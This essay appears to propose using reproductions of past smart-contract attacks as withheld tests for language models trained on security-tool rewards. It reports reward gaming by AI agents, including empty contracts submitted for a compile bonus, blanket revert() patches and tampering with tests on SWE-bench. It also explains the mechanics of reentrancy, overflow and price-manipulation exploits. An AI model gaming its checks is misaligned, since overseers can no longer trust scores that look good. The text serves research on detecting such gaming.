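# Reproductions of past smart-contract attacks as withheld tests for AI-written Solidity

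## Smart contracts, automatic checks and withheld tests

A smart contract is a program that runs on a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers maintain together. It usually holds money and pays it out according to its code. On Ethereum, the best-known blockchain for such programs, developers mostly write them in Solidity. Researchers have begun training language models to write safer Solidity by scoring their output with automatic security checkers. This training may make a model's code safer, or it may only make the model better at satisfying the checkers. Thieves have attacked hundreds of real contracts, and volunteers have rebuilt many of those attacks as small programs that anyone can run. If researchers keep these programs out of training, they might be able to use them to check whether the training made a model's code safer.

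### Contracts and transactions

Users operate a contract by sending it transactions, which are signed messages that name one of the contract's functions and supply its inputs, often with some currency attached. The function may then call other contracts. *Smart Contract Invariants Protect Against Cybercriminals* (Bobadilla, Afrin and colleagues, 2026) bases its defence on transactions being atomic, meaning that either all of a transaction's changes take effect or none do. If a condition in the code fails, the transaction reverts and all of its changes are discarded. Solidity's `require` statement sets such a condition. Programmers can use it to enforce an invariant, a condition that must always hold, so that any transaction that would violate it reverts.

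Unlike ordinary software, smart contracts mostly go unpatched, because nobody can edit a contract's code once it is on the blockchain. *Smart contract security*, a guide on Ethereum's official site, adds that stolen funds are mostly impossible to recover. One workaround is to have users interact with a "proxy" contract, which keeps the balances and forwards each call to a separate contract holding the logic. The owner can later point the proxy at new logic. Many projects never set this up. *CyberChainBench* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found a proxy in only 153 of the 541 real incidents it collected. Even a proxy helps only after someone has noticed the flaw, and an attacker may need only one transaction to empty the contract, so a great deal depends on the checks developers run before deployment.

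A small example will serve for all of those checks. This function lets a depositor take money back:

```solidity
function withdraw() external {
    uint256 owed = deposits[msg.sender];
    (bool sent, ) = msg.sender.call{value: owed}("");
    require(sent);
    deposits[msg.sender] = 0;
}
```

`withdraw` looks up how much the caller (`msg.sender`) has on deposit, sends that amount, confirms that the payment went through and then sets the record to zero. Suppose the contract holds 10 ether (Ethereum's currency) from other people and an attacker deposits 1. The attacker uses their own contract, and on Ethereum, receiving ether can trigger a contract's code. That code calls `withdraw` again. The first call has not yet set the record to zero, so the record still shows 1 ether and the contract sends another. The attacker can repeat this until the contract is almost empty.

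Programmers call the flaw reentrancy. The fix given in Solidity's official documentation, under *Security Considerations*, is to move one line so that the contract zeroes the record before sending the money.

### What the checking tools examine

Security tools for contracts fall into a few long-established types. Huang and colleagues cite one well-known tool for each: Slither for static analysis, Mythril for symbolic execution and Echidna for fuzzing.

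Slither examines source code without running it. It works out which statements can follow which, then applies a library of detectors, each a rule for one suspicious pattern. The reentrancy detector flags `withdraw` because the function calls an outside address before changing a record it has already read. Slither lists each finding with its location and a severity rating. Putting the change before the call removes the finding. Slither is fast but poor at detecting omissions. *SPLASH* (2026) notes that static analysers for code in general do well with dangerous code that is present, but that a missing check often leaves no pattern for a rule to match.

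Symbolic execution replaces actual inputs with unknowns. Mythril uses it to follow the compiled program's branches and collect the conditions an input must meet to reach each point. In our function, one route to the payment line requires the caller's recorded deposit to be above zero. A solver then checks whether any real values meet all the conditions at once. If they do, Mythril returns a warning with sample transactions that lead to the dangerous point, in this case a payment to an address the caller chooses, made before the record changes. The number of possible paths multiplies as the program branches. *LLAMA* (2025), which proposes its own fuzzer, reports that symbolic execution takes too much computing time and that choosing which paths to explore is difficult. In practice, a run stops at some limit, so a clean report covers only the paths the run reached.

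To use Echidna, the programmer first writes a property that should never fail, such as "the contract holds at least as much ether as it owes". The tool then sends random series of transactions and reports a series that breaks the property if it finds one. It needs whole series because, as *EchoFuzz* (2026) explains, a contract's behaviour depends on the transactions that came before. If every call to `withdraw` comes from an ordinary account, the function behaves correctly, however many calls Echidna makes. The property breaks only if the test includes a contract that calls back when it receives money.

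A clean result means only that no rule matched, or that a search found nothing before it stopped. Huang and colleagues also argue that traditional tools cannot analyze economic conditions that span several contracts. For example, a lending contract that takes its prices from a small exchange can lose its funds to someone who pushes the price up for a single transaction, even if every line of the contract is correct.

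### From a verdict to a reward

Tool verdicts are useful for training models because tools can check far more code than human auditors can. In *A Preference-Driven Methodology for High-Quality Solidity Code Generation*, Peng, Yin and colleagues (2025) started from 104,640 functions written by language models, too many for a team of auditors to read.

In the usual form of reinforcement learning, the model writes several versions of a program, a scoring routine grades each one, and training makes programs like the higher-scoring ones more likely. A grade from a compiler, static analyser, symbolic executor or fuzzer is a tool reward. *SecureCodeRL* (2026) lowers the reward for Python programs that pass their functional tests but trigger serious findings in a static analyser. For Solidity, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Secure and Explainable Smart Contract Generation*, add up weighted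 yes-or-no scores for compiling, security and format.

Peng and colleagues trained a model on pairs of candidate functions, and Slither's findings helped decide which of the two the model should prefer. They report that the share of problems on which at least one of five attempts was free of high-risk findings rose from 11.8% to 62.5%. But they also used Slither to grade the attempts, so the result is good evidence that the model learned to write code that passes Slither's checks, and much weaker evidence that the code would withstand real attacks.

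Suppose that, in the `withdraw` example, a model earns one point for an empty list of findings. It can earn the point with the correct repair, which is to move the last line up so that the record is zeroed before the payment. It can also remove the payment altogether, since a function that never sends money has no reentrancy. Or it can zero the record in time but let any caller withdraw from anybody's account, provided the analyser has no rule for that mistake. All three versions earn the same point, so the reward does not steer training towards the correct repair.

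Blind spots and reward gaming are different failures that are easy to confuse. A blind spot is a class of flaw that a tool misses whether or not anyone has optimised against the tool. Reward gaming is a rise in reward that comes from exploiting errors in the score, without the improvement the score was meant to measure. The Qwen Team, which develops Alibaba's language models, makes much the same distinction in *The Verification Horizon* (2026), between wrong passes that arise passively from gaps in a test and those that arise because a model exploits a shortcut.

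*Peer Pressure* (2026), which trains attacking and defending models against each other, gives some idea of how much a static analyser can miss, though in general code and not in Solidity. It compares the analyser's verdicts with the results of running exploits on 600 code changes. The two agreed on 546. Of the 175 changes that the analyser passed as clean, 19 had a working exploit, or about one in nine. The analyser's verdict did not decide whether an attack counted as a success, so there is little reason to attribute these misses to gaming. I would not apply the rate to contracts, because about two thirds of the sample was exploitable to begin with. The analyser also flagged 35 changes that no exploit managed to trigger. Some of those will be false alarms, and others may be flaws that the exploits were too weak to reach.

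Gaming of automatic checks is also well documented. At one stage, Huang and colleagues gave AI agents 0.3 points for any attack program that compiled, and agents submitted empty contracts to collect the bonus. In ordinary programming, the Qwen Team measured how often models solved tasks by illegitimate means, such as tampering with the tests or looking up the published solution. Across three versions of SWE-bench, a standard set of software repair tasks, the rate was 28.57%. It fell to 0.56% after the team filtered out badly designed tasks and monitored the models' behaviour. The team argues more broadly that every automatic check only approximates what people want, and that training against the check widens the gap between the two.

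A blind spot in the tool can do harm during training even without gaming. As the flaws the tool detects become rarer, a growing share of the remaining flaws are ones it cannot detect.

### DeFiHackLabs

One remedy is a withheld test, which neither the model nor the training process sees or gets scores from. The test should also make different mistakes from the tool that supplied the reward, so that it can catch that tool's errors. Real attacks are appealing for this purpose because somebody found a way to take the money, regardless of what the tools had reported.

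DeFiHackLabs is the main public collection of exploit reproductions, also called proofs of concept. These are runnable tests that re-enact a documented attack against the original contracts. They are written in Solidity and run under Foundry, a toolkit for building and testing contracts. "DeFi" is short for decentralised finance, which covers lending, trading and similar services that run on smart contracts. A security specialist who goes by SunSec founded the collection. The repository dates from 10 June 2022, according to Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software.

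Each attack has its own file. In *Foundry for studying hacks*, Ogurtsov explains the file for a theft from CowSwap, a trading service. Its `setUp()` function creates a fork, a local copy of a real blockchain's state at a chosen block, or batch of transactions (here, number 16,574,048). The `testExploit()` function then carries out the attack on the copy, where the old balances are in place and no real money can move. Foundry also provides commands that no live chain would allow, such as making a call in another account's name. Some files are longer, such as the one for Hundred Finance, a lending service, which contains three contracts because the attacker had used several. The repository's front page lists each incident's date, a short label for the cause, the loss, the command that runs the test and usually a link to an analysis.

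Other reproductions are very short. SafeMoon, a token project, lost $8.6 million in March 2023 because its `burn` function, which destroys tokens, did not check whose tokens the caller was destroying. The main part of the reproduction printed by Huang and colleagues is a single call to that function. A missing check like this leaves a pattern rule little to match.

The collection has grown quickly. Ogurtsov, in an undated article, counted more than 300 attacks, and the copy of the front page at Ecosyste.ms, with entries up to spring 2025, gives 565. Huang and colleagues started from 690 reproductions in a snapshot of March 2026, and Bobadilla and colleagues counted 871 attacks as of August 2026, 359 of them on Ethereum. These totals are not quite comparable, since Huang and colleagues were left with 541 after dropping duplicates and incidents they could not resolve. Volunteers supply much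 of the material. A contest in July 2024 brought in 73 reproductions, according to the project's page at Gitcoin, a funding platform. Some of the growth seems to come from contributors adding old cases, since the oldest entry on the 2025 list is from November 2017, while the Ethereum attacks in the August 2026 count go back to July 2017.

### The question

Can these reproductions, kept out of training, show when a good tool score is false?

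The obvious experiment is to compare a model before and after training on a reward from an automatic checking tool, recording both its tool score and how often the withheld attacks succeed against its code. If the score rises but the attacks succeed as often as before, the higher score does not reflect better protection against those attacks. The model has not necessarily gamed the reward, because attacks that exploit flaws the tool can't detect would still succeed even if training removed every flaw it can. The sign of gaming is that attacks still succeed through flaws the tool normally catches, but the tool no longer warns about them.

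Reproductions of past attacks are hard to use as withheld tests for several reasons. Each one attacks a single contract at one address, so it must be adapted before it can test a new contract. A successful attack proves that a flaw exists, but a failed one proves little, because it tries only one route and would also fail against a contract that refused every transaction. The files have also been public since 2022, and the *DeFi Hack Labs* page in the practice-target directory of OWASP, a software-security foundation, shows 6,557 GitHub stars. Leaving the files out of the reward does not remove them from a model's earlier training data, and Huang and colleagues concede that leading models may already have seen them.

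No published study appears to have run this whole experiment. Researchers have run parts of it, mostly for other purposes, so any answer has to combine their results.

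## How a past attack becomes a test of new code

A DeFiHackLabs file never calls a model's new contract, so researchers must either put the new code where the old contract was or rewrite the attack to fit the new code. Their choice affects what a pass or a fail means. A 2018 theft is a good example because one line of code contains the flaw and one other line repairs it.

### The BeautyChain overflow

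BeautyChain was a project with its own token, BEC. The token's contract had a function, `batchTransfer`, that paid the same amount to several people at once. In simplified form:

```solidity
function batchTransfer(address[] _receivers, uint256 _value) public {
    uint256 cnt = _receivers.length;
    uint256 amount = cnt * _value;
    require(balances[msg.sender] >= amount);
    balances[msg.sender] -= amount;
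    for (uint256 i = 0; i < cnt; i++) {
        balances[_receivers[i]] += _value;
    }
}
```

The type `uint256` holds whole numbers from 0 to 2²⁵⁶ − 1. In the Solidity of 2018, a result too large for that range started again from zero, as a three-digit counter shows 000 after 999. CIRCL's *CVE-2018-10299* (2018), an entry in a public catalogue of software flaws, describes an attack that uses two receivers and a very large value. The attacker chose 2²⁵⁵. Two times 2²⁵⁵ is 2²⁵⁶, one more than the largest number that fits, so `amount` came out as 0. The contract checked that the attacker owned at least 0 tokens, deducted 0 tokens, and credited each receiver with 2²⁵⁵ units. Bobadilla and colleagues put the loss at about $900 million.

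Their repair is one line, placed before the multiplication:

```solidity
require(_value <= uint256(-1) / cnt);
```

Here `uint256(-1)` is an old way of writing the largest `uint256` value, 2²⁵⁶ − 1. With two receivers, the division rounds down to 2²⁵⁵ − 1, so the attacker's value is over the limit by one. The line rejects every multiplication that would wrap and no others, because if M is the largest value and n the number of receivers, a whole number v is at most M/n exactly when n × v is at most M.

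### Where to put the new code

To test whether a model would have avoided this mistake, researchers could give it the old contract, ask for a repair, and test the repaired version in place of the original, with the same balances and users. This is the easiest test to build, but the request reveals that the contract has a flaw. Huang and colleagues' patch task also gives the model the type of flaw, the affected function and the attack transaction. A model that can repair an overflow when told to look for one might still write one when asked only for a payment function.

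Deleting the body of the vulnerable function and having the model write a new one is closer to ordinary programming. For `batchTransfer`, the request might be to pay the same amount to every address on a list, with no mention of overflow. *SecRepoBench* (Shen, Dilgren et al., 2025) has 318 tasks like this, built from C and C++ projects. Each task removes the region that a real security fix changed. Where the fix only added a check, the task also removes some neighbouring code, because the model might otherwise infer from the shape of the gap that a check belonged there. *SecRepoBench* tests the model's code with the project's own unit tests, then with the input that crashed the vulnerable version.

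*A.S.E 2.0* (Yu, Lian and colleagues, 2026) takes much the same approach with 145 tasks in seven languages. It sorts the results into four groups: code that does not build, code that fails the functional tests, code that passes those tests but can be exploited (labelled "correct but exploitable"), and code that passes the tests and withstands the exploit. Neither benchmark covers Solidity, but the design does not depend on the language.

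Two of their findings would also matter for contracts. Adding a single insecure example to the project code shown to the model raised the rate of correct but exploitable code by 6.3 percentage points. An old contract that repeats its mistake in several functions could have the same effect, so anyone comparing a model before and after training should keep the surrounding code fixed. They also found 8 tasks in which the security requirement couldn't be inferred from the request or the relevant parts of the project. A model can work out an overflow bound from arithmetic, but it can't work out which accounts may call a function if the developers never wrote that down.

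People who use AI models to write Solidity often want a whole contract. The generator in *SmartEval* (2026) works from a structured description of what the contract should do and aims for 150 to 400 lines. Testing a whole contract would be the most realistic kind of test, but also the hardest to score, because there is no old contract for the new one to replace and researchers would have to adapt the attack to each new contract.

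### What has to match

For a repaired contract or a rewritten function, the new code has to fit the old contract's place in four respects.

The model's contract must have the same interface as the original. A transaction identifies a function by a four-byte code computed from the function's name and the types of its inputs. If the model renames `batchTransfer`, or changes the type of `_value`, the old attack calls a function that doesn't exist in the new contract. The attack fails, and a careless scorer records the contract as safe. In *PoCo*, Andersson, Bobadilla and colleagues (2026) allow for a similar problem when they run exploits against patched contracts. If a patch changes the contract so much that the exploit no longer compiles, they call the result inconclusive and examine the case by hand.

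The new code must also keep the old storage layout. Solidity assigns variables to numbered storage slots in the order the programmer declares them, and it packs small adjacent variables into the same slot. *EVMPatch* (2020), which presents a tool for patching live contracts, warns that adding, removing or reordering a variable can make the new code read the wrong slots. Suppose the model declares a new variable above `balances`. The contract then reads everyone's balance from slots where the old contract never wrote anything, and finds zeros. Every honest payment fails, but the BeautyChain attack could still succeed because it needs a balance of only 0.

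Researchers usually replace a contract's code on a fork with Foundry's *etch* command. According to its documentation, *etch* does not run the constructor, the part of a contract that sets initial values. If a repair adds a payment limit that the constructor sets to one million, the limit will be 0 in the replay and honest payments will fail. The researcher has to call a separate set-up function or write the missing value into storage by hand.

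The choice of compiler version and settings can also decide whether an attack works. Ethereum gains new machine instructions from time to time, and a fork of a 2018 block cannot run code that uses instructions added later. Bobadilla and colleagues therefore compile for the same version of Ethereum's virtual machine as the original contract. The version of Solidity matters just as much. Since version 0.8, released in December 2020, arithmetic that would wrap round reverts by default. If researchers compiled the model's `batchTransfer` with version 0.8, the BeautyChain attack would fail whatever the model had written. For the same reason, this attack has little bearing on most contracts written today. *EVMPatch* compared automatic repairs with handmade ones, and compiled the handmade versions with the original contracts' exact compiler version and optimisation settings.

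A contract written from scratch may not match in any of these ways. Researchers can dictate the function names in the specification, but they still have to deploy the contract, invent balances for it, set up any other contracts the attack relied on, and rewrite the attack. If the rewritten attack fails, the contract may be safe, the rewrite may contain a mistake, or the contract may lack the feature that the thief abused. Nobody has used the contract, so there are no honest transactions to replay, and somebody has to write functional tests. Shen and colleagues make a similar point about BaxBench, an earlier benchmark that has models write whole server programs and relies on handwritten tests for both correctness and security.

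The audit step in *SmartEval* avoids this work by returning a list of issues and a grade from A to F. But unlike a replay, a grade is a judgement about the code, so it may share the errors of the tool that supplied the reward. Before trusting a rewritten attack, researchers would at least want to see it succeed against a deliberately flawed contract with the same functions and fail against a sound one.

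### Running the replay

Suppose the attack was the fortieth transaction in block N, and the new code can replace the old contract. The replay starts from a fork at block N − 1, with every balance and price as it stood at the end of that block.

This is slightly too early, because thirty-nine transactions came before the attack in its own block. Any of them may have changed a price or balance that the attack depended on, so the testing program has to run them first. Foundry's *createSelectFork* can fork at a block number, but if it is given a transaction's identifier instead, it also replays the earlier transactions in that block.

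Next the researcher replaces the contract's bytecode, the compiled code that the blockchain runs. The storage stays as it was, so the new code starts with the old balances. PondeReplay, the replay framework that Bobadilla and colleagues built, makes the replacement before it runs the earlier transactions in the block. In a busy block, some of those transactions may use the same contract, and small differences in how they run can add up until the fork no longer matches history. Running the earlier transactions on the original code and then replacing it should avoid this problem.

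The attack then runs in two forms. One is the DeFiHackLabs reproduction, where the researcher has to insert the new code after the `setUp()` function makes its own fork. The other is the thief's real transaction, with the same inputs, gas limit and sequence of calls. Foundry's *transact* fetches that transaction and executes it on the current fork.

Bobadilla and colleagues require both the reproduction and the real transaction to fail, which makes sense because each has a weakness. The reproduction is somebody's reconstruction and may leave out a detail that mattered. The real transaction is complete, but the attacker calculated its amounts for the old code, so a harmless change could make those amounts wrong.

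It also matters where the attack fails. Bobadilla and colleagues confirm that each attack stops at the vulnerable step, with the error message of the guard they added. Model-written code will not have an agreed error message, so a scorer would have to check whether the attacker still made money. Huang and colleagues count an attack as blocked if it reverts or yields less than 1% of the original profit.

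Finally, Bobadilla and colleagues collect the honest transactions, meaning every transaction from before the attack that reached the changed function. For BeautyChain, there are 43,952. They write that no existing tool could replay real history against altered code, but *EVMPatch* came close in 2020. Its patch tester, built on a modified Ethereum client, ran past transactions on both the old and the patched code and listed those that behaved differently. For BeautyChain's token, BEC, it replayed 424,229 transactions and identified one attack. It replayed more transactions than Bobadilla and colleagues collected because it covered the whole contract and continued into 2019.

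However, past transactions are not labeled as legitimate or malicious. In another token, HXG, the patch stopped a transaction that did cause an overflow. A person had to inspect it to see that the sender was only destroying tokens by sending them to an address that nobody can use. *EVMPatch* counts it as a legitimate transaction that the patch broke.

### Three traces

A replayed transaction can turn out differently from the original for reasons unrelated to the new code. PondeReplay handles this by comparing three traces, or records of what a transaction did. The original trace comes from the blockchain. The recompiled trace comes from running the transaction against the old source code, recompiled without changes. The hardened trace comes from running the transaction against the same source with the guard added.

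The original and recompiled traces should match. If they don't, the replay has failed to reproduce the original execution, and the transaction counts as inconclusive. Otherwise, PondeReplay compares the recompiled trace with the hardened one. Those two runs use the same fork, block state and transaction inputs and differ only in the guard, so the guard must have caused any difference between their traces.

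Comparing the hardened trace directly with the blockchain's record would mix up the two sources of difference. For example, Ethereum measures computation in gas, and a transaction reverts if it exceeds the gas limit its sender set. PondeReplay allows extra gas so that the guard can run, so a transaction that ran out of gas in 2018 can succeed in the replay. A direct comparison would suggest that the guard caused this success, but the recompiled version succeeds too, even though it has no guard.

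One BEC transaction was such a case. Another 43,951 had the same outcome with and without the bound. The last one was inconclusive because it had run out of gas on the real chain, though its recompiled and hardened traces agreed.

Two traces agree only if they match on whether the transaction succeeded, which calls it made to other contracts and how each call ended, and what it changed in storage, within a small numerical tolerance. Comparing only success or failure would not be enough, because a contract can continue after one of its calls fails, so two runs can both succeed but do different things.

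This works well for a one-line guard. When a model has rewritten a whole function, the comparison still isolates the effect of the change, but the change is now the entire function. The new version might keep an extra record or make its calls differently and still serve users well. The patch tester in *EVMPatch* has a similar limit because it assumes that a patch adds no instructions that write to storage or call another contract. A fair test of rewritten functions would have to compare results that users care about, such as how many tokens each account ends up with.

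### Fixes that pass for the wrong reason

Stopping one recorded attack is easy. Here are two bad repairs for `batchTransfer`, invented for illustration. Either line would go at the top of the function.

```solidity
revert();                     // constructed: refuses every call
require(_value != 2**255);    // constructed: refuses a single number
```

A function that always calls `revert()` blocks the attack, but it also blocks legitimate transactions. A two-sided check prevents this patch from passing by requiring both that the attack fails and that legitimate transactions still work. Huang and colleagues found that agents inserted `revert()` in this way when the reward didn't check legitimate transactions. The tests for legitimate transactions also need to be tested. Yu, Lian and colleagues wrote a version of every task that rejects all requests, to confirm that their functional tests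 would fail it, and they had to strengthen the tests for 6 tasks before every such version failed.

Banning the number 2²⁵⁵ is worse, because it passes the two-sided check. The recorded attack fails, and honest payments all go through, since no honest holder has 2²⁵⁵ units to send. But a thief can name four receivers and a value of 2²⁵⁴, and the total is again 2²⁵⁶, which wraps to 0. Numbers that aren't powers of two can also work. With three receivers and a value of (2²⁵⁶ + 2)/3, the total wraps to 2, so the thief needs to start with only two of the token's smallest units.

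| Version of `batchTransfer` | Recorded attack (2 receivers, 2²⁵⁵) | Variant (4 receivers, 2²⁵⁴) | Honest payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | succeeds | succeeds | work |
| With the bound on `_value` | fails | fails | work |
| `revert()` (constructed) | fails | fails | fail |
| Ban on 2²⁵⁵ (constructed) | fails | succeeds | work |

Researchers who study automatic repair call this overfitting. Williams, Avraam and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling Practical Shortcomings of Patch Overfitting Detection Techniques*, define an overfitted patch as one that passes the given tests but is still incorrect. *ExploreRepair* (2026) uses the word more narrowly, for patches that pass the exploit test but fail the project's unit tests. Its overfitting rate would count `revert()` as overfitted but the ban on 2²⁵⁵ as a successful repair, so a low rate doesn't show that the patches removed the flaws.

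Real programmers make the same kind of mistake. *P2Patch* (Iranmanesh, Moradi Sabet and colleagues, 2026) describes a flaw in plexus-utils, a Java library that unpacks archives. A malicious archive could write files outside the folder where the user was unpacking it. The 2016 repair checked that each file's full path began with that folder's path, but it compared the two as strings, so `/tmp/x/target_EVIL/f` passed the check when the folder was `/tmp/x/target`. The repair stopped the reported attack, but for more than nine years an archive could still write to a neighbouring folder whose name began the same way.

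To find such gaps, they had one AI agent patch a program and another attack the result. Across 101 known vulnerabilities in C, C++ and Java, the attacking agent found a different working exploit in 41% of runs after the patch had blocked the original one. The next patch then had to stop each new exploit. They scored the final patches on a separate set of exploits that neither agent had seen, because blocking an exploit that guided the repair is poor evidence that the repair is complete. The final patches stopped 84.7% of the attacks that the official fixes had blocked, compared with 78.1% for an agent that patched only once.

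The 41% comes from repair, where the patching agent can see the exploit it is trying to block. A model that writes `batchTransfer` without knowing about the theft has no reason to single out 2²⁵⁵, so passing the recorded attack is stronger evidence in that setting, provided the model does not remember the attack from its training data. The model might still write incomplete protection without seeing any test, such as capping the number of receivers at one hundred or checking paths the way plexus-utils did.

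A withheld test should include variants of each attack as well as the recorded one. Variants of the BeautyChain attack only require choosing a number of receivers and computing a value that makes the total overflow. Writing variants for other flaws takes more work, and Yu, Lian and colleagues did so for only 40 of their 145 tasks. Scorers also need an "inconclusive" verdict in addition to "blocked" and "exploited". Iranmanesh and colleagues use it for timeouts, failed builds and missing test files, since otherwise a broken test would look like a successful repair.

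### Telling gaming from a blind spot

With a test like this in hand, researchers can follow a model through training on a tool reward. They save copies of the model along the way, give each copy the same tasks, and set aside the outputs that pass the tool. Then they run the withheld test on those outputs and compute

share = (outputs that pass the reward but fail the withheld test) ÷ (outputs that pass the reward)

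Generated code can fail because the attack works or because legitimate transactions no longer do. Both should count as failures, since one way to pass an analyser's checks is to delete the payment code, but it helps to record them separately. Inconclusive results should be excluded from the calculation.

Consider an invented example that covers only exploitable outputs, in which researchers collect 100 outputs before training and 100 after. Before training, 40 pass the tool, and the attack succeeds against 8 of those, or 20%. After training, 80 pass, and the attack succeeds against 32, or 40%. The tool score has doubled, and training did some good, because the number of outputs that pass the tool and withstand the attack rose from 32 to 48. But the number that pass and are exploitable rose from 8 to 32, so a pass is now weaker evidence that an output can withstand the attack. One would expect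 this result if the model had learned to exploit the tool's errors.

Now suppose that only 16 of the 80 are exploitable. The share is still 20%, as it was before anyone trained against the tool. Twice as many exploitable outputs pass, but only because twice as many outputs pass overall. This suggests that the tool had a blind spot from the start, since a model that was learning to fool it should make the tool's clean verdicts less reliable.

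The share can also rise without gaming. For example, the 40 outputs that passed before training might all be simple contracts, 20% of which have a flaw that the tool cannot detect. Training might then remove the detectable flaws from 40 complicated contracts, 60% of which also have the undetectable flaw. That would add 24 exploitable passes to the original 8, making 32 of 80, the same figures as above. Researchers can guard against mistaking such a rise for gaming by computing the share separately for each task, so that they compare simple contracts with simple contracts.

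They can also check whether the successful attacks used flaws that the tool normally reports, which would be a sign of gaming. This check is useful even if the share stays steady, because gaming on some tasks could cancel out real improvement on others.

The samples are also small. With 40 and 80 outputs, the 20-point rise has a 95% margin of error of about 16 points either way, even if every output is independent. Outputs written for the same old contract are not independent. Yu, Lian and colleagues had the same problem with software projects, six of which supplied 67 of their 145 tasks, and they treated the project as the unit in their statistics.

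One real value for this kind of share can be calculated from the results of Shen and colleagues, with unit tests in place of a security tool. GPT-5, the best model they tested without an agent framework, passed the unit tests on 54.1% of tasks and passed both the unit tests and the exploit test on 39.3%, so about 27% of its working code was still exploitable. We can't tell how much of that 27% is a blind spot without the same figure from before and after training against those unit tests.

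## Retrospective studies of what analysis tools miss in real attacks

Researchers can measure what an analysis tool misses without training a model. They run the tool on human-written contracts that attackers later exploited and check whether it reports the flaw used in the attack. Nobody optimised these contracts against the tool, so reward gaming can't explain the misses. The miss rate can therefore serve as a baseline for models later trained on the tool's verdicts.

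Most surveys of contract flaws have not checked their findings against real exploits. *SoK* (2025), a review of the root causes of real attacks, counts only three earlier surveys that did.

### Five tools and 127 attacks

The best-known study of this kind is *Smart Contract and DeFi Security Tools* (Chaliasos, Charalambous and colleagues, 2024). It covered 127 attacks from a catalogue of 181, keeping those that exploited a contract's code or a service's financial design. These 127 attacks caused losses of $2.3 billion. The study tested five tools that run without human input, chosen from 75 candidates: Slither, Mythril, the fuzzer ConFuzzius, the early symbolic executor Oyente, and Solhint, a linter that checks code against simple rules. Each tool had up to an hour per contract, with all its security detectors on.

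The study matched each tool's detectors to the catalogue's types of flaw to decide which attacks the tools could be expected to catch. An attack was in scope if at least one tool had a detector for its type. This rule is generous because a detector may cover only part of a type. Slither, for example, recognises only some of the mistakes that lead to faulty access control. Even so, only 32 of the 127 attacks were in scope.

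The tools detected 11 of those 32 attacks. All 11 were reentrancy attacks, and together they had cost $149.8 million. Slither found all 11, Mythril found one of them, and the other three tools found none. The tools missed the other two reentrancy attacks in the sample and all 19 in-scope attacks of other kinds.

The largest group outside the tools' scope was 42 attacks on contracts that lacked necessary logic or checks. Another 29 attacks manipulated an on-chain oracle, a source from which contracts read prices. Smaller groups involved malicious contracts posing as ordinary tokens, or tokens that did not follow the usual standard. Four of the five tools could look for integer overflow, which caused none of the 127 attacks.

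Eleven out of 127 is less than 9%, but this probably understates the share of all flaws that the tools can find. If a developer fixes a flaw before deployment because of a Slither warning, that flaw never reaches a catalogue of attacks, so the catalogue overrepresents flaws that tools miss. New code from a model has not been checked and fixed in this way, and may contain more flaws that Slither can find.

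The figure also holds only if a developer would have acted on the right warning. Slither reported 69 other reentrancy findings alongside the 11 correct ones. Chaliasos and colleagues did not check them by hand, but they argue that most such findings must be false alarms or impossible to exploit, since the contracts held millions of dollars and attackers had a strong incentive to try. A reward that subtracts a point for each finding would penalise a model for many harmless patterns.

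### Newer evaluations

More recent work reports better results for reentrancy but gives little reason for optimism about other vulnerabilities. In *Where Do Smart Contract Security Analyzers Fall Short?*, Abdelaziz, Alsaghir and Ali (2026) tested six analysers on 653 real contracts, 378 vulnerable and 275 safe. They covered reentrancy, arithmetic errors and functions that let a stranger destroy the contract. They left out oracle manipulation and attacks using flash loans (loans taken out and repaid within one transaction) because they expected detection rates close to zero.

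Four of their analysers also appear in the older study, so we can compare the results for reentrancy:

| Tool | Real attacks detected (of 13) | Vulnerable contracts detected (of 95) |
|---|---|---|
| Slither | 11 | 94 |
| ConFuzzius | 0 | 93 |
| Oyente | 0 | 92 |
| Mythril | 1 | 19 |

ConFuzzius and Oyente score almost perfectly in one column and very poorly in the other. Differences in tool versions and time limits may explain some of this, but the two sets of contracts were also identified in different ways. Abdelaziz and colleagues labelled a contract as reentrant if it had a function that sends money with `call()` before updating its records. Slither's rule looks for much the same pattern, so a high score partly reflects the similarity between the rule and the labelling criterion. The 13 attacked contracts were in the catalogue because someone had stolen from them, whether or not they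 fitted the pattern.

The tools did worse on the other types of flaw. Slither missed 49% of the contracts that a stranger could destroy, and Mythril missed 70%. For arithmetic errors, Mythril missed 89%, while Osiris, a symbolic executor specialised in them, missed 13%. These errors still matter in old contracts. *The ack3 H1 2026 DeFi Incident Dataset* (Gattermayer, Kalivoda and Bašović, 2026) records a loss of $26.44 million at Truebit Protocol in the first half of 2026 from an unchecked overflow in a legacy contract.

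Language models have shown a similar gap between simple examples and real code. *An empirical analysis of vulnerability detection tools for solidity smart contracts* (2025) found that ChatGPT-4o detected flaws much less well in 400 real contracts than in a curated set of deliberately simple ones. Because of this kind of gap, Bobadilla and colleagues chose DeFiHackLabs attacks over teaching examples for their study of guards.

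Static analysis can do better than pattern rules. *Program Analysis for High-Value Smart Contract Vulnerabilities* (2025) acknowledges that people who secure contracts place little value on static analysis tools, but argues that automated analysis can pinpoint valuable flaws. It looks for unusual code by combining a more precise static analysis with a statistical comparison against many deployed contracts. In principle, this could expose a missing check if most similar contracts have it.

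### When no line looks wrong

Some of the attacks outside the tools' scope exploit code in which every line does what its programmer intended. EGD Finance paid users rewards in its own token, EGD, and calculated them roughly like this:

```solidity
uint256 price  = reserveUSDT * 1e18 / reserveEGD;
uint256 reward = quota[msg.sender] * 1e18 / price;
```

The two reserves are the amounts of EGD and USDT, a token worth about a dollar, in an exchange pool. Such a pool lets people trade one token for the other at a rate that keeps the product of the reserves constant. The factor `1e18` preserves precision, because Solidity has no fractions.

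Suppose the pool holds 1,000 EGD and 1,000 USDT (the numbers are invented, and I ignore fees). One EGD costs $1, so a user who is owed $100 receives 100 EGD. If the user first borrows 9,000 EGD and sells them to the pool, the pool holds 10,000 EGD and 100 USDT, because the trade keeps the product of the two balances the same. The calculated price drops to one cent, and the contract pays the user 10,000 EGD. The user then reverses the trade and repays the loan, all in the same transaction.

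In a price-manipulation attack, the vulnerable contract relies on a price that a trader can move. Its arithmetic is correct, and its code contains no reentrancy. A rule that flagged every contract that reads a pool's reserves would also flag many sound ones.

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Price is Only the Symptom*, collected 276 attacks from October 2020 to March 2026 in which the attacker corrupted a value that a contract used to make a financial decision. They call this economic-state manipulation and put the losses at $524 million. In about 27% of the attacks, as in the EGD attack, a contract read a live market price directly. In another 26%, a token's own code changed the pool's balance outside normal trading. The LUME token, for example, let anyone burn the pool's tokens, which moved the price. A tool that checked only where a contract got its prices would have missed the cause.

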